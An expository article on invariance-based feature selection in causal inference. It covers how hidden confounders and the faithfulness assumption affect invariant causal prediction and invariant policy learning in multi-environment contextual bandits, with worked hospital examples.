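# Invariance-based feature selection when a hidden variable affects the reward, and the faithfulness assumption

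## Environments, hidden causes and the faithfulness assumption

Invariance-based feature selection chooses which measured variables, or features, to base a prediction or decision on when the data come from several different settings, called environments. These may be hospitals, countries, periods of time or experimental conditions. For each candidate set of features, the method compares how the outcome depends on those features across environments, and it keeps the sets for which the dependence stays the same. Users of the method hope that a relation that held in all the known environments will also hold in a new one.

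The idea comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what happens when somebody intervenes in a system. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognising in 1943 that an outcome keeps the same relation to its causes when other things change. Inferring causes from a stable relation is a much more recent idea and harder to justify. It is hardest to justify when an unmeasured variable affects both the outcome and the features, because a stable set of features may then not exist, and a set that looks stable in the data may do so only by coincidence. Faithfulness is the assumption that such coincidences do not occur.

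### A feature that fails at the next hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested the networks on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A neural network trained on X-rays from both institutions scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

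Part of the drop arises because a network can use the site an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so predicting pneumonia from the site alone would give an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A network trained to identify the site was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's appearance predicts pneumonia in the pooled data but does not help predict it in Indiana.

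To check that the unequal rates were responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of about 5%. When both halves had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the training institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The study could not identify every difference between the hospitals (Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled by a more liberal standard), but the experiment does show that the unequal rates both improved the network's performance on the training institutions and worsened it in Indiana. A feature like the token is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training environments through a relation that can change in others.

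Other shortcuts involve a hidden variable. *Toward universal representations of the living* (2026) describes a hypothetical early-warning system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, partly from how a hospital's staff order laboratory tests. Let X be the number of tests ordered for a patient at hospital e. Suppose that X depends on the hospital's habits and on how ill the patient looks to the doctor, U, which no database records. Suppose also that a decision-maker wants the patient's recovery score, the reward R, to be high. A policy is a rule that maps observed features such as X to actions such as a transfer to intensive care. U is a hidden confounder because it affects both X and R but is not in the data.

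### Causal graphs with the environment as a node

A structural causal model turns a story of this kind into equations. Each variable gets one equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the hospital example, with illness on a scale from 0 to 10, the model might be

U = noise

X = h + U

R = 10 − U + noise

where h is the number of tests that the hospital orders for everybody. The equations are asymmetric, like assignments in a computer program. Doubling h changes X and leaves R alone, and an intervention on X replaces the equation for X and no other.

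The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here U → X and U → R. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) add a node e for the environment, with an arrow to every variable whose equation differs between environments. Since h differs between hospitals, the example also has the arrow e → X. In their models, an environment may change the equations of the features and hidden variables, but never the reward's equation.

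One can tell from such a graph which variables must be independent when others are held fixed. The rule, called d-separation, is based on three small patterns.

In a chain such as e → X → R, the environment e affects the reward R through a feature X, and holding X fixed blocks this path. If X is a drug dose, for example, recovery will differ between two hospitals that prescribe different doses, but among patients on the same dose the hospital makes no further difference.

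In a fork, such as X ← U → R, a common cause produces an association between two variables that do not affect each other. For example, sicker patients (U) get more tests (X) and recover less well (R), so test counts predict recovery. Among equally ill patients, test counts do not predict recovery. Holding U fixed closes the path between X and R, but this is impossible while U is hidden.

A collider works the opposite way. In e → X ← U, two arrows meet at X, and the path is closed unless we hold X fixed. Suppose two hospitals admit equally ill patients, so that hospital and illness are unrelated. One orders two tests for every patient and the other orders five, and both add one test for each point of a patient's illness score. Among patients with six tests, those in the first hospital have an illness score of 4 and those in the second have a score of 1. Within this group the hospital predicts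 illness, although neither affects the other. Holding fixed an effect of the collider, such as the laboratory bill, has much the same effect.

A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has nothing downstream of it in S. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

### Invariance in the graph and in the data

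A set of features S is d-invariant if it d-separates the environment from the reward. When the reward also depends on an action, Saengkyongam and colleagues apply this definition to the graph in which only the features in S have arrows into the action, because a policy that uses other features would open paths through the action. In the hospital example, leaving the action aside, the only path from environment to reward is e → X ← U → R, where X is the test count. Because X is a collider, the path is blocked unless we condition on X. So the empty set is d-invariant, and no d-invariant set contains the test count.

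An analyst can't observe the graph but can examine the distribution of R given the features in S. A set S is statistically invariant if this distribution is the same in every environment considered. In the example, patients with six tests have an average recovery score of 6 in the frugal hospital and 9 in the generous one, so {X} is not statistically invariant. The empty set is, because the distribution of recovery over all patients is the same in both hospitals. If the environment label is treated as a random variable, statistical invariance means that R is independent of the label given S. Patel (2026) proves this in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, assuming that the environments cover the same range of feature values, since the hospitals can't be compared at values where one of them has no patients.

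Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the distribution. This holds automatically in a structural causal model with independent noise terms. Faithfulness is the converse condition that every independence in the distribution comes from a d-separation in the graph.

By the Markov condition, every d-invariant set is statistically invariant. A set that fails an invariance test is therefore not d-invariant, sampling error aside, and this conclusion does not require faithfulness. Inferring that a set is d-invariant because it passes the test does require faithfulness. The distribution of R given S may be the same across environments because S blocks every path, or because some paths are open and their effects cancel. The test cannot distinguish these cases, and only the faithfulness assumption rules out cancellation.

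Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give an example in which everything is observed. The reward has two direct causes, and the first also lowers the second:

X₂ = −X₁ + noise

R = X₁ + X₂ + noise

Raising X₁ by one unit adds one to R directly and subtracts one through X₂. The three environments are one without intervention, one that sets X₁ to zero and one that sets X₂ to zero. In the first two, R equals the noise of X₂ plus R's own noise. In the third, R equals X₁ plus R's own noise. If X₁ has the same distribution as the noise of X₂, R has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set then passes an invariance test at any sample size, even though the paths e → X₁ → R and e → X₂ → R are both open in the graph.

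The example needs a coefficient of exactly −1. The usual defence of faithfulness is that such exact cancellations have probability zero in linear models whose coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. However, we cannot distinguish a near cancellation from an exact one with a finite sample.

Saengkyongam and colleagues need only the part of faithfulness that concerns independence between reward and environment given sets of features. Separately, they require the recorded environments to differ enough for an invariance among them to extend to the rest. The test uses data only from recorded environments, so a set of features may pass because those environments were too alike. For example, if two hospitals have the same testing habits, {X} passes a test that compares them, and no assumption about the graph can correct this.

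### Invariant causal prediction

The best-known method based on invariance tests is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced to find the direct causes of an outcome. Given p features and data from at least two environments, ICP works as follows.

1. For every subset S of the features, the empty set included, test at level α (0.05, for example) the hypothesis that the distribution of R given S is the same in all environments.
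2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to all the subsets kept.

The first step can use any of several tests. Peters and colleagues propose two for linear models. The faster one fits a single regression of R on S to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the part of R that the regression does not explain. It then compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the remaining environments, and rejects S if either differs by more than would be expected by chance.

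In the illustration, X₂ and X₃ are the direct causes of the outcome, and an intervention on X₃ creates the second environment. The set {X₃} fails the invariance test because its regression coefficient changes between the environments. {X₄} also fails because, although its coefficients look similar, the residuals vary more in one environment than in the other. Only {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₃, X₄} pass, and their intersection is {X₂, X₃}, the correct set of direct causes.

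With real data, more sets of variables usually pass the test. Peters and colleagues analysed records of 4,739 American pupils to find what affects whether they complete a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived nearer to or farther from a four-year college than the median distance of ten miles. Of 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed. After they merged the 90% confidence intervals from all these sets, the pupil's score on an achievement test and whether the father lacked a college degree still had intervals that excluded zero. Both are plausible causes, though nobody knows the true causes to check them against.

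The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−α, every feature it returns is a direct cause of R. If the data include all direct causes of R and no environment changes the equation for R, then that equation and its noise fix the distribution of R given its direct causes, so this distribution is the same in every environment. The full set of direct causes is therefore statistically invariant, and a valid test keeps it with probability at least 1−α. The method returns the intersection of the sets that the test keeps, so whenever the full set of direct causes is kept, every returned feature belongs to it.

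This guarantee requires only one of the 2^p tests to be correct. It doesn't require faithfulness, because it doesn't matter why the other sets pass. A cancellation can only add sets to the list of those that pass, and an added set cannot enlarge the intersection. In the example with the coefficient of −1, the empty set passes, so ICP returns no variables. It therefore misses two causes but includes no false ones.

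Faithfulness matters again when the aim is to identify all the direct causes rather than a subset of them. Patel shows that every set containing all the direct causes and no effect of R, direct or indirect, is also invariant, so passing the test does not single out the causes. For the intersection to equal the set of direct causes, the environments must disturb the system in enough places, and their effects must not cancel. Patel calls this last requirement a faithfulness-type condition and notes that it can fail in ordinary models, for instance when the outcome responds to one cause only up to a ceiling. Bühlmann points out that faithfulness also matters when there are too many features to test every subset. Analysts then often begin by discarding features that look irrelevant in a regression on the pooled data, which would remove a direct cause whose influence cancels before any invariance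 test.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the test. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. ICP kept its rate of false selections within the guaranteed 5%, while every competing method exceeded 40% in some of the systems. Their test is well suited to linear systems with Gaussian noise. Patel tried tests for general, nonlinear relations and found that two natural designs rejected truly invariant sets in 49% and 100% of trials at a nominal rate of 5%. The best design he tried still rejected too many. Such a test can reject the set of direct causes, and the proof then no longer applies.

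The remaining conditions on the world are that the environment does not act directly on the reward and that all direct causes of the reward appear in the data. If the first condition is violated, the graph has an arrow e → R that no set of features can block. Usually every set then fails the invariance test and ICP returns nothing, which is safe but useless. A hidden variable that directly affects the reward violates the second condition.

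### What a hidden variable changes

A hidden cause of R is harmless if it is unrelated to the observed causes of R and no environment affects it. It then acts as additional noise, and Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds. A hidden confounder U, however, is related to the features. The full set of direct causes includes U, and no test can condition on U, so the set that the proof relies on is not among the sets that can be tested.

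Hidden variables matter for decisions because, as Saengkyongam and colleagues prove, a learner in their setting can otherwise pool the data, use every feature and ignore invariance. When a learner does need invariance, ICP's guarantee is not enough, because the policy needs a full set of features as input and the guarantee covers only the features that all accepted sets share.

An invariant set does not always exist. In the hospital example one did, because leaving out the test count X was enough. But suppose tests also help patients recover, which adds the arrow X → R to the graph. Leaving X out now leaves the path e → X → R open, and including it opens e → X ← U → R. Since there are no other features, neither choice gives an invariant set.

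A decision-maker can't always trust a set that passes the invariance test. The set may have passed because it blocks every path from the environment to the reward, or because a path through the hidden variable cancels against another. When all the direct causes are observed, an accidental cancellation can make ICP miss some of them, but with a hidden confounder it can put a shortcut into the policy.

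## A decision problem in which one feature stays reliable

Saengkyongam and colleagues illustrate their theory with a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. It has two observed features, one hidden confounder and two actions. Only one of the features keeps the same relation to the reward in every environment.

The decision problem is a contextual bandit, which repeats in independent rounds. In each round an agent sees some features, chooses an action and receives a reward, without learning what reward the other actions would have brought. A doctor treating a series of patients is in roughly this position. In the offline version the agent can't experiment and has to learn from a log of past rounds, in which an earlier policy chose the actions. Saengkyongam and colleagues add environments to this setup and call the result a multi-environment contextual bandit. Each round takes place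 in one environment, which the log records, and the features and hidden variables may arise differently in different environments.

Since a policy may earn different amounts in different environments, Saengkyongam and colleagues score it by its worst result, which they call the robust policy value:

V(π) = minimum over e of E[R | policy π, environment e]

The minimum covers every environment where the policy might be used, including those missing from the log. An agent can't compute this score from the log alone, but under certain conditions it can still find the highest-scoring policy.

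### The equations and the paths

The example has these equations, in which each noise term has mean zero:

U = noise

X₁ = γₑU + noise

X₂ = αₑ + noise

R = β₁X₂ + U + noise, if A = 0

R = β₂X₂ − U + noise, if A = 1

The action A might be a choice between two treatments, and U a genetic trait that nobody has measured. A high U makes treatment 0 work better and treatment 1 work worse. X₂ might be the patient's age relative to some reference, with an average αₑ that differs between hospitals. X₁ might be a blood marker that reflects the trait with a strength γₑ that depends on the hospital's laboratory. If two laboratories report the marker on opposite scales, γₑ changes sign between them.

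The graph has the arrows e → X₁, e → X₂, U → X₁, U → R, X₂ → R and A → R, plus an arrow into A from each feature the policy uses. The table shows which paths from the environment to the reward are open for each of the four possible feature sets. A path is absent if it needs an arrow into A from a feature outside the set.

| Path | No features | {X₂} | {X₁} | {X₁, X₂} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e → X₂ → R | open | closed | open | closed |
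| e → X₂ → A → R | absent | closed | absent | closed |
| e → X₁ → A → R | absent | absent | closed | closed |
| e → X₁ ← U → R | closed | closed | open | open |

The first three paths are chains, so each closes when we hold the feature on it fixed. In the last path X₁ is a collider, so any set that contains X₁ opens it. No other feature can close it, because the only other variable on the path is U, which is hidden. A is a collider on all the longer paths, which keeps them closed.

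{X₂} is therefore the only d-invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a policy d-invariant if it uses only the features of a d-invariant set, so here a d-invariant policy may use X₂ but not X₁.

### What each policy earns

Suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = −1, αₑ = 0 for every e, and every noise term is normally distributed with variance 1. Apart from its own noise term, the reward is X₂ + U under treatment 0 and −(X₂ + U) under treatment 1. A doctor who knew U would choose treatment 0 whenever X₂ + U is positive.

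For a policy that uses only X₂, the best estimate of X₂ + U is X₂ itself, because U is unrelated to X₂ and averages zero. The policy therefore chooses treatment 0 when X₂ is positive and treatment 1 when it is negative. Its reward is |X₂| plus or minus U, and the U term averages zero. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the expected reward is about 0.80. The calculation does not involve the coefficient γ, so the expected reward is the same in every environment.

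In an environment where γ = 1, X₁ is the sum of U and noise of equal variance, so the best estimate of U is X₁/2. Given enough data from this environment, a policy trained on both features learns to choose treatment 0 whenever W = X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. Its reward is V = X₂ + U when W is positive and −V when W is negative.

For normal variables with mean zero, the average of this quantity is √(2/π) × Cov(W, V) / SD(W). The reason is that the best prediction of V from W is W multiplied by Cov(W, V)/Var(W), and |W| averages √(2/π) × SD(W). If the policy moves to an environment with a different γ, then

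Cov(W, V) = 1 + γ/2

Var(W) = 1 + (1 + γ²)/4 = (5 + γ²)/4

and the expected reward is

√(2/π) × (2 + γ) / √(5 + γ²).

The table compares the two policies with the best policy that somebody could train on both features in the environment itself.

| γ | X₂ alone | Both features, trained at γ = 1 | Best possible in this environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
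| −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 1.10 |

In the training environment, using the marker as an extra feature raises the average reward by 0.18. At γ = 0 the marker is pure noise, and basing some decisions on it lowers the average reward by 0.09. At γ = −1 it is as informative as in training, but in the opposite direction. At γ = −3 the policy does worse than giving everybody the same treatment, which yields an average reward of zero.

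This cannot be detected from the γ = 1 data, because the two-feature policy is the best one in that environment. More data from the same environment would only confirm that.

### What holds beyond the example

An agent can ignore the environments if the observed features explain every shift that the environments cause in the reward. Formally, the full set of features must d-separate e from R. For a patient with given features, each action then has the same expected reward in every environment, so the best action is also the same. Data from a single environment would be enough to learn it, and pooling several environments only provides more data.

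This condition fails in the example because the hidden trait and the environment both affect the marker. A hidden confounder alone would not break it. If every laboratory had the same γ, there would be no arrow e → X₁, so the path through U would disappear and the policy that uses both features would be best in every hospital.

When the condition fails, the agent can restrict itself to the features in a d-invariant set. Given the values of those features, each action again has the same expected reward in every environment. So if a policy is the best of those using the set in the recorded environments, it is also the best of them in all other environments. This assumes that every environment covers the same range of feature values, so that the policy never has to extrapolate.

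Saengkyongam and colleagues use this to show that, in every environment, an optimal d-invariant policy earns at least as much as the best constant action. The result requires little more than the existence of a d-invariant set. Choosing the best action for each kind of patient cannot do worse on average than choosing one action for all of them, if the agent is right about which action is best for each. A policy based on an unstable feature has no such guarantee. In the worked example, the two-feature policy earns less than the constant treatment when γ is less than −2.

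However, a policy could meet this lower bound and still be far from the best available. To show that a d-invariant policy is the best choice in the worst case, Saengkyongam and colleagues must specify which features it may use and how strongly the environments can change.

### Features that no invariant set can contain

X₁ in the example is strongly non-d-invariant, meaning no d-invariant set can contain it. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a graphical criterion under which a feature is strongly non-d-invariant if the environment acts on it directly and a hidden variable connects it to the reward, as in e → X₁ ← U → R. Any feature downstream of such a feature is also strongly non-d-invariant, because conditioning on a collider or any of its effects opens the path between e and R.

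A feature can be related to the hidden variable and still be reliable. In a larger graph, Saengkyongam and colleagues include a third feature, X₃, which U affects but the environment does not. The set {X₂, X₃} is d-invariant even though X₃ is confounded with the reward. In the worked example, X₃ could be a second marker that the same laboratory measures for all hospitals, with X₃ = U + noise. A policy that uses X₂ and X₃ would earn 0.98 in every environment, because X₃ is related to U in every environment as X₁ was in training. An agent that discarded every confounded feature would needlessly lose this gain.

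It seems natural, then, to keep every feature that is not strongly non-d-invariant. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if some d-invariant set exists and every hidden variable directly affects the reward, this set is d-invariant and contains all other d-invariant sets. The resulting policy is the best d-invariant policy in every environment, because it can use all the information that any other d-invariant policy uses. The agent can find it by comparing rewards in only the recorded environments.

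The condition on hidden variables looks technical but is hard to do without. Consider the path

e → Xₐ ← U₁ → X_b ← U₂ → R

where U₁ affects two features but not the reward. The path has two colliders, Xₐ and X_b, and it opens only if we hold both fixed. Either feature can therefore be harmless alone, while the two together are not. If U₁ also had an arrow to R, then holding Xₐ fixed would be enough to open the path e → Xₐ ← U₁ → R, and Xₐ would have to go whatever else the set contained. When every hidden variable affects the reward directly, an agent can judge the features one at a time. Otherwise it may have to choose between incompatible combinations.

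The appendix to the paper gives an example where this choice has no right answer. There are four features and four hidden variables, two of which affect only features. The sets {X₁, X₄} and {X₂, X₃} are both d-invariant, but no set of three or more features is. The graph is symmetric, so {X₁, X₄} may earn more in the recorded environments while {X₂, X₃} earns more in a new one. An agent that compares their rewards in the log therefore can't tell which is better in the worst case. It is guaranteed only to do no worse than a constant action.

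It is hard to know whether real problems satisfy the condition. A hidden variable that affects only one feature is harmless, because it can count as part of that feature's noise. Hidden variables cause trouble when they affect several features without directly affecting the reward. A patient's diet, for example, may change several blood values but have no direct effect on recovery from an operation. Such variables are likely to be common when there are many measurements per patient.

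### When the unstable feature is worth using

Worst-case optimality also depends on which environments are possible. A confounding-removing environment is one in which the strongly non-d-invariant features have no connection to the hidden variables. In the example, this is an environment with γ = 0, where X₁ is pure noise. No policy can earn more than 0.80 there, so if such an environment is possible, no policy has a worst case above 0.80. The policy that uses X₂ alone is then optimal in the worst case, because it earns 0.80 in every environment.

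For the general theorem, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that every environment has a confounding-removing counterpart in which the observed features have the same distribution. Without matching distributions, the rewards in the confounding-removing environment may be too high to affect the worst case. Suppose that only two environments are possible, one with α = 0 and γ = 1 and the other with α = 5 and γ = 0. The second removes the confounding, but almost every patient in it has a large positive X₂, so both policies choose treatment 0 and earn about 5. The first environment is therefore the worst case for both, and the policy that also uses the unstable feature earns more there, 0.98 compared with 0.80. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that the assumption holds if the environments include arbitrary interventions on the features that the environment affects.

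If the shifts are mild, the unstable feature can be worth using in every environment. By the formula above, the two-feature policy earns more than 0.80 whenever γ is greater than 1/4. For example, if γ always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the policy earns at least 0.87. An agent that left out the marker for the sake of invariance would then discard useful information to guard against environments that never occur.

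The case for invariance also assumes that the agent cares about its reward in the worst environment. If the agent instead wants a high average reward, and γ is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the policy trained at γ = 1 beats X₂ alone when p exceeds about 72%. A policy that gave the marker less weight would beat X₂ alone on average for any p above one half, although it would still do worse in environments where γ = −1. A hospital choosing between these policies needs to judge how likely such environments are and how bad it would be to fail in one, which an invariance test does not measure.

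### Testing with somebody else's actions

The argument so far assumes that the d-invariant sets are known. An agent that has only the log must test for them, and the earlier policy that produced the log can distort the test. Suppose that this policy used both features. The table of paths for {X₂} left out e → X₁ → A → R because a policy that uses only X₂ has no arrow from X₁ to A. That arrow exists in the log, and holding X₂ fixed does not close the path. A direct comparison of hospitals can therefore reject {X₂} even though it is d-invariant.

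The distortion can be large. In the worked example, two hospitals have γ = 1 and γ = −1. In both, the logged policy gives treatment 0 with probability 0.9 when the marker X₁ is positive and 0.1 when it is negative. Among patients with the same X₂, the average reward is then 0.45 in the first hospital and −0.45 in the second, because patients tend to receive the treatment that suits their hidden trait in the first hospital and the other treatment in the second.

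Comparing only patients who received treatment 0 does not solve the problem. The treatment is downstream of X₁, a collider, so selecting patients by treatment opens the path e → X₁ ← U → R. Patients on treatment 0 have an average U of 0.45 in the first hospital and −0.45 in the second.

The remedy is to resample the log so that it looks as if a different policy had chosen the actions. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, developed the method, and Saengkyongam and colleagues apply it separately in each environment:

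1. Choose a test policy that uses only features in the set S under test.
2. Give each logged round a weight, the probability of its action under the test policy divided by the probability of the same action under the logged policy.
3. Draw a smaller sample of distinct rounds, favouring rounds with high weights.
4. Run an ordinary invariance test on the new samples.

For {X₂} in the example, the test policy could give everybody treatment 0. Rounds with treatment 1 then have weight zero, and rounds with treatment 0 have weight 1/0.9 if the marker was positive and 1/0.1 if it was negative. The resampling therefore favours patients whom the logged policy would usually have treated differently, and the marker no longer influences who is in the sample. The average reward for a given X₂ is X₂ in both hospitals, as invariance requires.

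Weighting is common when the aim is to estimate an average, but a test statistic usually can't be written as a weighted average of single rounds, so Thams and colleagues resample instead. They draw distinct rounds because repeated ones can distort a test's result. For example, in a test of whether any exact value occurs with positive probability, copies of one round would wrongly count as evidence that one does.

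Thams and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the combined procedure has the same error rate as the original test if the resample size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of logged observations and the squared weights have a finite average. The second condition holds if the logged policy gave every action some fixed minimum probability. A log in which doctors always followed a strict rule would not qualify, because it contains no patients who show what the other treatment would have done.

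The square-root condition limits how fast the number of rounds used in the test can grow with the size of the log. The square root of 81,000 is about 285, but the theorem does not prescribe a specific number, and in practice Saengkyongam and colleagues choose it with a heuristic. The test may still use far fewer rounds than the log contains, which makes a weak dependence on the environment harder to detect.

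### Choosing the test policy

Saengkyongam and colleagues run a test on the resampled data that is similar to ICP's residual test, but they use the Kruskal–Wallis test to compare the residuals. It ranks all residuals and checks whether they tend to rank higher in some environments than in others.

Under the faithfulness and heterogeneity assumptions, a set that is invariant under one policy using its features is invariant under all such policies, so one test policy per set is enough in principle. With a real test, the choice of policy still matters. Suppose we test {X₁, X₂} in the two hospitals with γ = 1 and γ = −1, with equal amounts of data from each. If the test policy gives every patient treatment 0, the marker's opposite relations to the reward cancel in the pooled regression, and the marker's coefficient is zero. The residuals are then U plus noise, with the same distribution in both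 hospitals, so the test would usually accept the set even though it is not invariant. If the test policy gives treatment 0 only to patients with a positive marker, the residuals average 0.56 in one hospital and −0.56 in the other, which is easy to detect.

Saengkyongam and colleagues propose searching for the test policy that gives the smallest p-value, since it is the most likely to expose a failure of invariance. They search on one half of the data and run the final test on the other half, because using the same data twice would make the test reject too often. An alternative that needs less computation is to test each constant action separately and correct for the number of tests. This avoids cancellations between actions, but it would miss the failure in the example with the two hospitals.

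The full procedure tests every set of features, learns the best policy for each accepted set and returns the policy with the highest estimated reward. If it accepts no set, it returns nothing. For larger problems, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest discarding features that do not predict the reward, or using a greedy search that adds or removes one feature at a time.

Intersecting the accepted sets, as ICP does, can also identify causes of the reward. With probability at least 1 − α in large samples, every feature in the intersection affects the reward, either directly or through other variables. This holds even with hidden confounders, as long as a d-invariant set exists, because such a set stays d-invariant when all features that do not affect the reward are removed. The guarantee is weaker than ICP's usual one, which concerns direct causes, but neither needs faithfulness. In the example,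 only {X₂} should pass, and X₂ does affect the reward.

### Two simulations

Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated a version of the example with three actions. They drew the coefficients in the reward equation from a standard normal distribution and the values of γ and α for each environment from a wider one.

In the first simulation, they assumed that the agent already knew {X₂} to be invariant. They trained one policy on X₂ and another on both features, using 10,000 observations from either two or six environments, and then evaluated both in many new environments. They measured regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and that of the best policy for the same environment. The regret of the policy trained on X₂ stayed below a fixed level however far the new environment was from the training environments. The other policy's regret had no such limit and was much larger in distant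 environments.

A policy that ignores the marker X₁ loses only the information X₁ carries about U, and this loss is limited because U has the same distribution in every environment. In the worked example, the policy that uses only X₂ has a regret of 0.30 at γ = −3 and never more than 0.33, while the two-feature policy has a regret of 1.31 at the same γ. When α also varies, a misleading marker can outweigh a strong signal from X₂ in the two-feature policy, and the loss then grows with the size of that signal.

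In the second simulation, the agent had to find the invariant set from the log of an earlier policy that used both features. Saengkyongam and colleagues ran the off-policy test on all four sets, with total sample sizes of 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The test accepted {X₂} at a high rate at every sample size. It accepted the other three sets less often as the sample grew, and at the largest sizes it accepted only {X₂}. For the same total number of observations, the test was better at rejecting the wrong sets when the data came from more environments.

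With fewer environments, the test accepted {X₂} in more than the intended 95% of runs. Saengkyongam and colleagues attribute this to estimating the expected reward from data. When they supplied the true expectation, the test accepted {X₂} at the intended rate.

The method therefore works when its assumptions hold, though it may need tens of thousands of observations even with only two features. With smaller samples it often accepts sets that contain the misleading marker, so passing the test is then weak evidence that a set is reliable. The simulation also used a single random draw of the coefficients for all 500 repetitions, so it does not show how the test performs when different influences nearly cancel.

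A decision also doesn't require full invariance. Suppose that better nursing at one hospital adds three points to every patient's recovery score, whichever treatment the patient receives. The distribution of the reward then differs between hospitals given any set of features, so no set is invariant. The sign of X₂ still indicates the better treatment, because both treatments gain the same three points. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, introduce a weaker condition called effect-invariance and prove that, under suitable assumptions, it is enough for a policy to carry over to new environments without data from them. They test for it directly, without assuming a causal graph. Effect-invariance helps when the environment raises or lowers the reward of all actions equally, but not when a hidden variable changes which action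 is better and every available feature has an unstable relation to that variable.

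## Hidden causes that leave no invariant set

The agent in the bandit problem could rely on X₂ because the hidden trait was unrelated to it. In other problems, no set of features has a stable relation to the reward. Whether such a set exists depends on which variables the environment shifts and where the hidden variables are in the graph.

### Two graphs without an invariant set

No invariant set exists if the environment e shifts a hidden variable U that directly affects the reward R, as in e → U → R, because only holding U fixed would close the path. Suppose that patients have an average illness score U of 6 at one hospital and 4 at another, that neither hospital records illness, and that recovery is R = 10 − U + noise. Average recovery is then 4 at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

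Recording a symptom reduces this difference but does not remove it. Let illness U have variance 1 within each hospital, and let a symptom X equal U plus noise of variance 1. For a patient with a given X, the best estimate of U is halfway between X and the hospital's average illness. Patients with the same X are therefore still one point sicker on average at the first hospital, compared with two points when the symptom is not recorded.

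Peters and colleagues exclude this case from ICP's assumptions, which allow no intervention on the outcome or on a hidden confounder. But a hidden confounder can remove every invariant set even when the environment leaves it alone. This happens when a feature X directly affects the reward, the environment shifts X, and U affects both. Suppose that

X = U + N

R = X + U

where X is the dose of a drug relative to some standard, U is a patient's unrecorded fitness and N is variation in dose due to the hospital's habits. Fitter patients tolerate larger doses and also recover better. All three variables average zero, and U has variance 1 everywhere. N is independent of U, with variance 1 at the first hospital and 3 at the second.

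The graph is the same as for laboratory tests that help patients recover, so neither the empty set nor {X} is invariant. Recovery has variance 5 at the first hospital and 7 at the second, which rules out the empty set. Among patients on dose x, the best estimate of fitness is x/2 at the first hospital and x/4 at the second, where the dose depends more on habit. Their average recovery is therefore 1.5x at the first hospital and 1.25x at the second, which rules out {X}.

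An invariance test should then reject every set. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, extend ICP to outcomes such as categories, counts and survival times. They predict the outcome and the environment from each set of features and test whether the two prediction errors are correlated. In their simplest example, X₁ causes a binary outcome, which in turn affects X₂, and the environment shifts both features. The model with both features predicts better, but only the model with X₁ alone is stable. If a hidden variable also affected X₁ and the outcome, no model would be stable.

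Kook and colleagues note that if the environment directly affects the outcome and faithfulness holds, their method is conservative and its output uninformative. The same should be true of the path e → U → R, because it affects the observed data in the same way as an arrow from e to R.

ICP can return no features in two ways. If the test rejects every set, some assumption has probably failed. If several sets pass but have no feature in common, all the assumptions may hold, and the environments may differ too little.

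### When another feature helps

Both graphs are instances of one pattern. No set of observed features d-separates the environment from the reward exactly when the graph has a path between them on which

- every observed variable is a collider, and
- every collider is a direct or indirect cause of the reward.

Graph theorists call this an inducing path. The path e → U → R qualifies because U, the only variable between e and R, is hidden and is not a collider. The path e → X ← U → R qualifies if X affects R, but not if X is only a symptom of U. In the first section, leaving out the test count was enough because tests did not affect recovery.

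Such a path is impossible to close because each collider also affects the reward. Leaving the collider out keeps its own effect on the reward open. Holding fixed the collider, or anything between it and the reward, blocks that effect but opens the path through the collider.

If the graph is known, checking one set is enough to determine whether an invariant set exists. This is the set of all observed causes of the reward, direct and indirect. If it does not d-separate e from R, no other set does.

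In the dose example, recording one more variable may or may not help, depending on its position in the graph:

| Additional feature | Position in the graph | An invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing guideline G | e → G → X, the environment's only route to the dose | {G, X} |
| Fitness test T, from which doctors set the dose | U → T → X, the only route from fitness to the dose | {T, X} |
| Heart function V | U → V → R, the only route from fitness to recovery apart from the dose | {V, X} |
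| Drug level in the blood M | X → M → R, the only route from the dose to recovery | none |
| Fitness questionnaire P, which doctors do not see | U → P | none |

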